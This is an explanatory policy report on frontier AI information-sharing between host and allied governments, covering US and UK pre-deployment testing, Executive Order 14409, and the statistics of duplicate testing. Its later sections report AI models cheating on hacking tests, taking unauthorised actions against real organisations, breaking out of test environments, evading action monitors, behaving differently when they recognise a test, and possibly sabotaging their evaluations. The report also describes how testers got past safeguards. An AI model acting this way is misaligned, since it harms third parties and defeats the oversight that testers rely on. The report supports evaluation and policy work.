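# Sharing frontier AI information with several governments instead of the host state alone

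## What is shared, with whom, and what it is meant to prevent

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, most of them American. The government of the country where such a company operates, the host state, can examine a new model before other governments do, decide who else may use it, and use it in its own agencies without outside scrutiny. One proposed check is to let other governments run the models too, or at least read reports of what the models can do. How well that would work depends on what the other governments receive, who gives it to them, and which abuse the sharing is meant to prevent.

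### Why frontier AI has a host state

The host state of a frontier developer is the country whose law governs the company and where it mainly operates. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make much the same distinction in *Sovereign by necessity?*, calling the United States and China "producer states" and every other country, to varying degrees, a "dependent state".

Which states host frontier AI depends on where the hardware is. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and most of them are in the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same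 research. Older figures of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union still circulate. They appear in Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, and come from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters as of May 2025. That count measured the performance of known clusters, while the newer one measures where chips went over several years, so the difference between 75% and 72% does not show an American decline.

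Frontier AI development, like AI computing power, is concentrated in American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American companies or belong to one, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US government can therefore reach a developer directly or through its cloud provider.

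Woodward and Rogoyski connect this to an older idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that a state at the hub of a global network, such as financial messaging, can cut others off and watch what passes through. The United States has both powers over AI services that foreigners use through an American company's servers. China would have the same powers over Chinese services, and it could restrict the next generation of its own firms' models.

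### Misuse and monopoly

Host-state misuse is a host government's use of frontier AI to take or abuse power, at home or abroad. For example, a government facing an election might run a frontier model over its citizens' private messages to identify people organising against it.

A monopoly exists when one government alone possesses or controls the most capable AI, and it can do damage even if that government behaves well. The United States came close to one in June 2026, when an export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The more specialised model returned at first only for approved American institutions and certain trusted partners. According to Anthropic, as cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, an early version of its strongest model found serious security holes in all the main operating systems and web browsers without human help. Countries without such a model have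 to defend the same software with weaker tools.

Either harm can occur without the other. A government can turn a model that the whole world rents against its own citizens, and a government with the only copy of the best model might use it only for drug research. The two harms also need different remedies. In the election example, giving an ally full access to the model would not make the host state's voters safer, because they need to know what their government does with the model, and a second copy abroad would not reveal that. A frank report on how well the model sifts intercepted messages might alert a foreign government or a court to the danger, but the host would still be the only one with the model. Handing over a full copy would end the monopoly on that model at once, but it would also put a second government in a position to misuse it.

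### From incident notices to model weights

What a developer or a government can share falls into a rough order, based on how much it lets the recipient learn and do.

The lowest level of sharing is the incident notice, an account of something that went wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment. A government can use such a notice to warn its own firms and check its networks for signs of similar break-ins, but it cannot tell from the notice how likely the model is to do it again.

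A capability report describes what a model can do and how dangerous that is, without providing the means to build it. In July 2026, the British and American testing institutes published a joint report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. A defence ministry can use these results for planning, and they do not give anyone the ability to carry out an attack.

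The reader of a report has to trust whoever wrote it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes reports ranging from a yes-or-no attestation to complete transcripts of a company's internal tests. The transcripts let an outsider catch bad methods and misleading results, but they may also contain details about particular pathogens or weak points in the safeguards, which would make them risky to share.

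Ordinary model access, which evaluators call black-box access, lets the recipient put questions to the model and read its answers. A government can use the model for its own work, including repairing its software, and can check some of a report's claims for itself. However, it will tend to underestimate what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues point out that refusals and filters hide what the model could do without them, and that limits on use may allow too few trials for a reliable result. The developer can also end the access, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could copy the sensitive data that foreign users send to its models.

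Developers can also provide access without safeguards, either by switching off the filters or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. This gets testers much closer to finding the limits of the model's abilities, but they could also use the model as a weapon. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and an intelligence service could do the same on a larger scale.

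Some testers also want to see inside the model. Grey-box access shows them part of its workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let them retrain it on their own data. White-box access lets them see all of its internal activity. Greater access allows better tests, but it also makes it easier to work out how the developer designed the model.

The names for these levels are not settled, so two governments could sign an agreement for "white-box access" and mean quite different things by it. Charnock and colleagues class a helpful-only model as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, in white-box access. Charnock and colleagues allow for white-box testing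 through an interface, with the weights still on the developer's servers.

Safeguard details come next. They include how the filters work, what threshold triggers them, and which prompts have defeated them. A friendly recipient can use this information to find gaps and help close them, but a hostile recipient or a thief learns how to bypass the protections on the public version, so a leak would hurt every country where the model is sold. Charnock and colleagues suggest showing such material only under supervision and for a limited time, and recording who viewed what.

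A recipient of training methods learns how to make its own model. The information shared includes the composition of the data, how the developer cleaned it, and how to generate more of it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish sharing training methods from sharing access. Sharing training methods can help a country become more independent but may also spread a dangerous technology, whereas access is easier to arrange but can leave the country dependent on the supplier.

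Training methods are of little use without the hardware to run them. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, on clusters that cost several times as much. Most of America's allies could not use the methods but China could, so sharing the same document with all of them would give China far more power than it would give those allies.

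The fullest form of sharing is to hand over a model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Some companies, such as Moonshot AI, publish their weights. The joint report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. For a government worried about being cut off, weights are the only form of sharing that gives lasting possession, but they cover only one model, and the host state will soon have a better one.

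### The recipients

Few governments have the staff to use the higher levels of sharing. The main foreign body that does is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests leading models before their public release and informs the UK and allied governments about emerging risks. This work also carries risks. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

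The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre changed its name after a presidential order of 29 September 2026, described on the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Its NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but nearly everything written about the centre uses the older initials.

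CAISI is not a neutral party between governments, because its duties include representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It also answers to the White House, which reined in the unit that June, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office.

The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Other countries have their own national institutes, and an international network of such bodies met in Seoul in July 2026. The last group is rival states, which for the United States means mainly China. Even joint research on safety could advance a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive facts about a strategic technology, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

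### Sharing by developers and sharing by the host government

AISI gets early access to models from the companies that develop them. A developer can offer a foreign institute any level of access that the host state's law allows. But a developer may know little about what an intelligence agency does with its model.

The host government does know, and it can also pass on its own test results, including classified ones. But it chooses what to pass on, and it is the party the arrangement is meant to check. The joint report on Kimi K3 was an easy case because the model was Chinese and neither the British nor the American government had a reason to hide its dangers. A report on a model the American military uses would be a much harder test. Developers can therefore do a good deal to prevent monopoly as long as the host government lets them, but that government holds most of the facts that would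 expose misuse.

### Before and during training

A government that first hears of a model when it is ready for testing may be months behind the host state. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what developers could disclose earlier. He starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The companies undertook to assess risks before and during training and to be open about how they do it. Where publication would add to the risk or give away too much commercially, they should still share the details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body". Belfield lists eight things they could share before a training run begins:

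- the expected start and end dates
- the amount of computation
- a description of the training data, for example whether it includes biological sequences
- the expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold
- the plan for monitoring the model during training
- the location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster
- the physical, personnel and cyber security measures
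- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

The first four items can be checked against one another. A long training run with a lot of data and computation should produce a very capable model, so a company that reports such a run but predicts modest abilities would raise questions. On most items, Belfield weighs the public benefit against commercial secrecy without setting a rule. He is firmer on security, saying that a company could state publicly that its protection is adequate and give the full details only to trusted actors such as its home government.

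Belfield is writing about host governments, which want to be sure that nobody is conducting a secret training run in their territory. An ally has a similar interest in runs in other countries, but some of the information is riskier to share with it. A run's dates, computation and expected capabilities would give the ally months of warning but very little help in building a rival model. Details of the security measures are more sensitive, because the host government needs them to protect the site and a foreign intelligence service would need them to break into it.

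The cluster's location may be hard to hide anyway. Belfield notes that satellite data can reveal gas turbines on a site or its connection to a nearby power plant, and that a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training. A foreign government could spot a site of that size without anyone's permission, though the images would not show what the model can do.

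## How the American and British pre-deployment testing agreements work

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its release. In both Britain and the United States, this testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Since June 2026 the American government has been adding a second, mostly secret review run by its national security agencies. Both the testing and the review matter to foreign governments, because testing is the main way they see an American model before the public does.

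### How the agreements came about

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, several leading developers accepted that governments should have a role in testing models before and after release. This was a political statement, and no company signed a contract. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST at about the same time.

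On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding to link the institutes. They agreed to work towards common testing methods, to run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and to explore exchanging staff. Such a memorandum records the parties' intentions and normally creates no legal duty.

The American institute reached its first two agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests and left out the other frontier companies.

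The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 and later reached agreements with more companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that the agency had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, but did not explain what had changed.

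Meta was conspicuously absent from the agreements. In June 2026 the White House publicly pressed the company to submit its models for testing, as OpenAI and Google were doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

### One model's path through testing

The testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is unusually well documented. Anthropic gave the first version to AISI, the British institute, before releasing it in June 2024. AISI tested it and passed the results to the American institute under the April memorandum, so a US agency received information about a US company's model from the British government. Anthropic disclosed the testing and the sharing of results when it released the model.

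By October, Anthropic had an upgraded version ready and the American institute had its own agreement with the company. Both institutes tested the upgrade before its release on 22 October. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They published their joint report on 19 November, four weeks after the model's public release.

Later tests have been broadly similar, but with more companies and deeper access. The developer has to consent at the start because AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. An American developer that stopped cooperating would break no British law. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to demand information.

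Once a company agrees, the testers usually get more than a paying customer would. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British testers tools and safeguard details that are not public, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Neither account suggests that the companies hand over their weights for ordinary tests.

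The American agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which probably means running the model on machines approved for secret work rather than through the developer's usual interface. Evaluators from across the US government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes of national security experts from several agencies. According to NIST, CAISI also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. A company that submits its model to a small standards office may therefore also be showing it to agencies that would like to use it.

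It is unclear how long the testers get. NIST's announcement sets no minimum testing period, and a short test can miss a lot. The two institutes acknowledged in their report on the upgraded Sonnet that they had limited time and resources.

The testers then give their findings to the developer. AISI says the purpose is to find weaknesses and help the company fix them, and the testers have found real weaknesses. But the company decides what to fix, and NIST calls the outcome "voluntary product improvements".

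Most of this work never becomes public. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The following month the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Wall Street Journal story that reported the pause, which was based on unnamed sources.

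The pause has not covered everything. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and the joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 followed in July. Both are about Chinese models, though the Kimi K3 report includes some scores for American models for comparison. A foreign ministry that relied on CAISI's public output would now learn more about Chinese models than American ones.

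CAISI has also had trouble staying staffed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could soften the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets.

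The British institute has a much larger budget than its American civilian counterpart, which is odd given that the United States is the host state. This gives the British something to offer in return for access. However, the comparison leaves out the American intelligence agencies, and the new executive order gives them the leading role.

The developer decides whether to release a model, and neither AISI nor CAISI can block the release. Their findings might persuade the developer to delay, or persuade a minister to act under some other law.

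### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns defending American computer systems. Section 3 created the new review of models and gave agencies 60 days to set it up.

The review starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the development of the benchmark and its threshold. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The threshold is secret, and officials will disclose it to developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework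 behind closed doors* (2026).

A developer that is unsure whether its model will count can ask the government during development. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, so a bank or a power company would be a natural choice.

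Under the order, the government sees the model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, and the public gets it after that. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead (e.g. Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The difference could matter a great deal to an ally. If a developer followed the order's sequence strictly, the United States would be the only government with the model for up to a month, and the public release might still be some way off.

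Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or officials define covered models too narrowly.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was alarmingly good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers. CAISI's own evaluations cover biological and chemical weapons, which is one reason the older agreements still matter.

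The administration has reportedly exempted American companies' open-weight models from the scheme, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. If so, the review would skip the releases that nobody can reverse. An exemption would do less harm to foreign governments than to the review, since those governments can download an open-weight model the day it comes out and test it without asking permission.

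#### What the order binds anyone to do

Developers do not have to take part. The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of when they release.

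That is a fair reading of the order, but the disclaimer only limits what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged. The government used one of those powers the same month, when its export order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini reports that the company strengthened their security before restoring them. Developers deciding whether to join a voluntary review have reason to consider these powers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, even calls the result a de facto licensing system.

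The government must itself meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure when it accesses a covered model. However, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that wanted compensation for a leak would have to rely on its access agreement or some other law.

WilmerHale also says the earlier Commerce Department arrangements lacked classified evaluation by national security agencies. This probably overstates the difference a little, because NIST had already provided for classified testing in May, with evaluators from other agencies. The order did change who makes the decisions. CAISI belongs to a civilian department that publishes technical standards, and section 3 mentions NIST only as a body to be consulted through the commerce secretary. The NSA now decides which models the order covers, and it would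 have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

Mingyan Liu objects to this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

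This would help with technical errors but less with host-state misuse, because the research centres work for the same government, and some of them for the same agencies. A foreign institute would be more independent, but the US government would have to trust it with the classified tests.

Liu also complains that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can tell who is eligible. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. The order directs agencies to make covered models available, where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It does not mention foreign governments, so an ally has even more reason than an American hospital to want published criteria.

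The order also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury with the NSA and other agencies. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and distribute patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. Much of the software is used worldwide, so foreign users should benefit from the patches. But a government outside the clearinghouse might not learn of a flaw until the patch arrived, while the NSA would have known about it for some time.

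#### The unpublished framework

The administration has not published the framework that would answer many of these questions. A White House official announced on 3 August that it was complete. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure the models or report the results.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day the White House went through the framework with a larger group of companies that, according to Forlini, included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework, and many observers had expected to read the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

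There are good reasons to keep part of it private. A published threshold might show a hostile developer how to stay just below it, and a detailed account of the security requirements could help a thief. Neither reason seems to apply to the rules on who may be a trusted partner.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's article appeared. Conner asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond.

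If the framework leaves AISI's separate arrangements with developers alone, AISI can go on testing covered models as before, perhaps at the same time as the Americans. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, it would get the model only after the US government had had access, and only if the US government agreed to its selection. If the framework rules out foreign governments, AISI would have to wait for the public release of the models that are best at hacking, at least where the developer had joined the scheme. A developer might argue, however, that lending a model to a testing institute is not a "release" under the order's wording.

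### What passes between AISI and CAISI

The two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Sonnet in 2024 and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards, and they shared the work on Kimi K3 in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published accounts of working with both institutes on the companies' safeguards. AISI called its collaboration with CAISI successful and cited it as evidence of the value of "UK-US partnership on AI security".

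These examples show that AISI and CAISI can compare findings on a model that both have or that a Chinese company has published. In the one documented case where only one of them had the model, the original Sonnet, Britain gave the information to the United States. Sharing in that direction gives the host state some help but does not help an ally trying to monitor it.

Much less is known about what the United States shares with Britain. Public sources do not show whether CAISI sends AISI its results on unreleased American models that AISI has not tested, or whether AISI learns about CAISI's evaluations in classified settings. It is also unclear whether anyone in Britain has seen the NSA's benchmark or the scores. Britain and the United States have long-standing channels for exchanging secret intelligence, so the scores could reach British officials without passing through either institute,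 and the public would probably not hear about it.

The April 2024 memorandum is a weak guide to current practice, because the American institute that signed it had a different name and answered to a different administration. NIST's current list of CAISI's duties includes securing American "dominance" of international standards but doesn't mention sharing results with allied institutes. CAISI may well share results anyway, as the Kimi K3 report suggests, but an ally could not use the list to insist that it do so.

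The developers' confidentiality terms are another obstacle. A company that shows the US government an unreleased model will want to limit who hears about it, and the order's nondisclosure requirements could stop American officials from telling their British colleagues what they found. The company could consent to the exchange or give the model to AISI directly. AISI's knowledge of an American model therefore depends mostly on the company that made it, and on the US government not interfering.

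## What a second government's testing adds to the first

AISI and CAISI often test the same model. The second set of tests takes time and money, but the second institute may find flaws the first one missed, and its staff may know about different dangers. It can also publish a result that the first government would rather keep quiet, and other countries may find that result easier to believe.

### Flaws and expertise

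The best public figures on flaws come from summer 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the GPT-5 model and of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach and to pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they later built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

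AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. It started in May and continued through both releases, in July and August, producing more than a dozen vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a general way past the safeguards, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. AISI also had help that no criminal would have, such as an exemption from account bans, and some of the flaws it reported would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

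These results are better evidence for the value of combining different expertise than for repeating the same tests. CAISI's team knew about computer security and AI agents, while AISI's knew about biosecurity and attacks on AI models. The teams mostly examined different things, so the results cannot show whether either would have missed the flaws the other found. A single government with both teams might have found just as much.

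Anthropic gave both institutes the same target, a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers that detect attempts to get harmful answers out of its models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, one of which led the company to redesign the system instead of patching it. But Anthropic credits the government testers collectively, so its account doesn't show which institute found which weakness. Neither company has published how many flaws only one institute found, which would be the most useful number.

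The joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 allows a comparison of the two governments' scores, but not of the flaws they found. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best older model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those that needed the skills of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best older model 46%.

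American tests suggested that o1 was better at hacking than older models, while British tests suggested it was worse. The full report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives the American scores a standard error of about eight percentage points and puts o1 within the margin of error of the best older models on the main British tests. A minister who saw only one government's figures might have read too much into them. The disagreement between the two sets made the uncertainty hard to overlook.

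Each side also had something the other lacked. Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the Americans with the hacking tests. The British had private challenges, which a model is less likely to have seen during training.

### How much a second look helps

In a made-up example, a model has one serious flaw, and each of two testers has a 60% chance of finding it. If their results are independent, the chance that both miss it is 40% × 40%, or 16%. Adding the second tester therefore raises the chance of finding the flaw from 60% to 84%.

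Real testers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a flaw that one misses may be hard for the other to find too. The correlation between their results is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the testers always succeed or fail together. If each tester has a chance p of finding the flaw and the correlation is r, the chance that both find it is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 0.6 and r at 0.5, that is 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. The chance that at least one finds it is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.72, or 72%.

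| Correlation | One or both find the flaw | The second finds it if the first missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 30% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second tester adds 12 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, half of what an independent tester would add. The first government could get the same benefit by improving its own institute until it found the flaw 72% of the time. Whether that would cost less than a second institute depends on how good the first one already is.

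A second tester makes a bigger proportional difference when flaws are hard to find. If each tester has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, two independent testers will find it 19% of the time, almost twice as often as one alone. If each has a 90% chance, two will find it 99% of the time, only a tenth more often than one alone.

Flaws in safeguards seem to be getting harder to find. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. When testing time is short, slower searches mean more missed flaws, which strengthens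 the case for a second tester.

Two testers will also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so 19% of the time. This hardly matters for a security hole, because a working attack proves that the hole exists. It matters more for a judgement such as whether a model would give real help to someone making a pathogen.

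### Why two institutes may miss the same flaw

AISI and CAISI share tools. AISI publishes Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, and several other national institutes use it, including in the United States (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The American institute adapted its hacking challenges to Inspect for the o1 test. If a bug in Inspect made a model look weaker than it was, both institutes could report the same wrong answer.

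A tool can also spread a security weakness to everyone who uses it. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment that AISI had developed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). Researchers at Frontier Security, an American company, disclosed the escape, as reported in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

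Staff exchanges, which the two governments agreed to explore in 2024, may give both institutes the same blind spots. AISI also recruited some of its early leaders from Google DeepMind. People who learned the work in the same few places will tend to look for the same problems.

Both institutes also depend on what the developer gives them. In the o1 test, they worked with an early version that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their tests to compensate, but both would have missed any ability that the remaining faults hid.

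The developer's help makes each tester better, but it can also make them more alike. Anthropic, for example, gave the institutes a record of known vulnerabilities so they could concentrate on the most promising areas. Suppose, again for illustration, that such help raises each tester's chance of finding a flaw from 0.6 to 0.75 but also raises the correlation between their results from 0 to 0.5. The pair would find the flaw about 84% of the time, almost the same as without the help, even though each tester had improved a great deal.

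The model may be the hardest source of shared error to remove. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, it may fool both governments' institutes in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the systems used to evaluate them, and warns that a misaligned model could sabotage such systems. Two governments that relied on the same model to check their tests would both be exposed to that sabotage.

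But if two institutes work completely independently, with different software, tasks and scoring, nobody can easily tell why their results differ. NIST says that CAISI and AISI are working towards best practices in measurement, which should make their results easier to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to share the testing software but keep separate, private sets of tasks.

The institutes could also divide the work so that each concentrates where the other is weak. The pair can then find more flaws than if their results were statistically independent. In the first example, a correlation of −0.25 between their results would raise the pair's chance of finding the flaw to 90%. But if just one institute examines a given danger, its government can keep the only result quiet, so the arrangement that finds the most flaws is not always the best check on a host state.

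### Results that one government cannot suppress

The American government has shown that it can stop its own institute, CAISI, from publishing. After news that CAISI's public reports had been paused in June, Senator Budd's office urged the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. The administration also declined to hand over key documents on its unpublished testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

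UK AISI continued to publish findings about American models. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It treats its counts of cheating as a minimum because its detection system may miss cases. One model, given a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, tried to get into AISI's testing systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

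On 2 December AISI published a broader warning, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers often use one AI model to watch another, reading its actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. The warning reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the warning, reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

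The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Ifeng puts the limit for earlier models at about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning will reveal less when the model can do that much without writing anything down.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring still useful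 but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

These findings matter to any government that plans to use AI agents in its ministries or armed forces. CAISI may have found the same things and told American agencies, but a foreign government or an American voter would have no way of knowing.

AISI also has reasons to withhold results. Its December tests included a model code-named DERWENT, whose developer it did not reveal. In the o1 test, the British institute withheld its biology findings, so the only public results on that subject were American. A second government may suppress a finding to protect a secret, keep a developer's cooperation or avoid a quarrel with an ally. When two governments have a finding, it can be published if either is willing, which is better than depending on one, but both may well have similar reasons to refuse.

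AISI also cannot publish results on a model it never receives. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it took AISI 17 days to regain access.

### Which findings other governments believe

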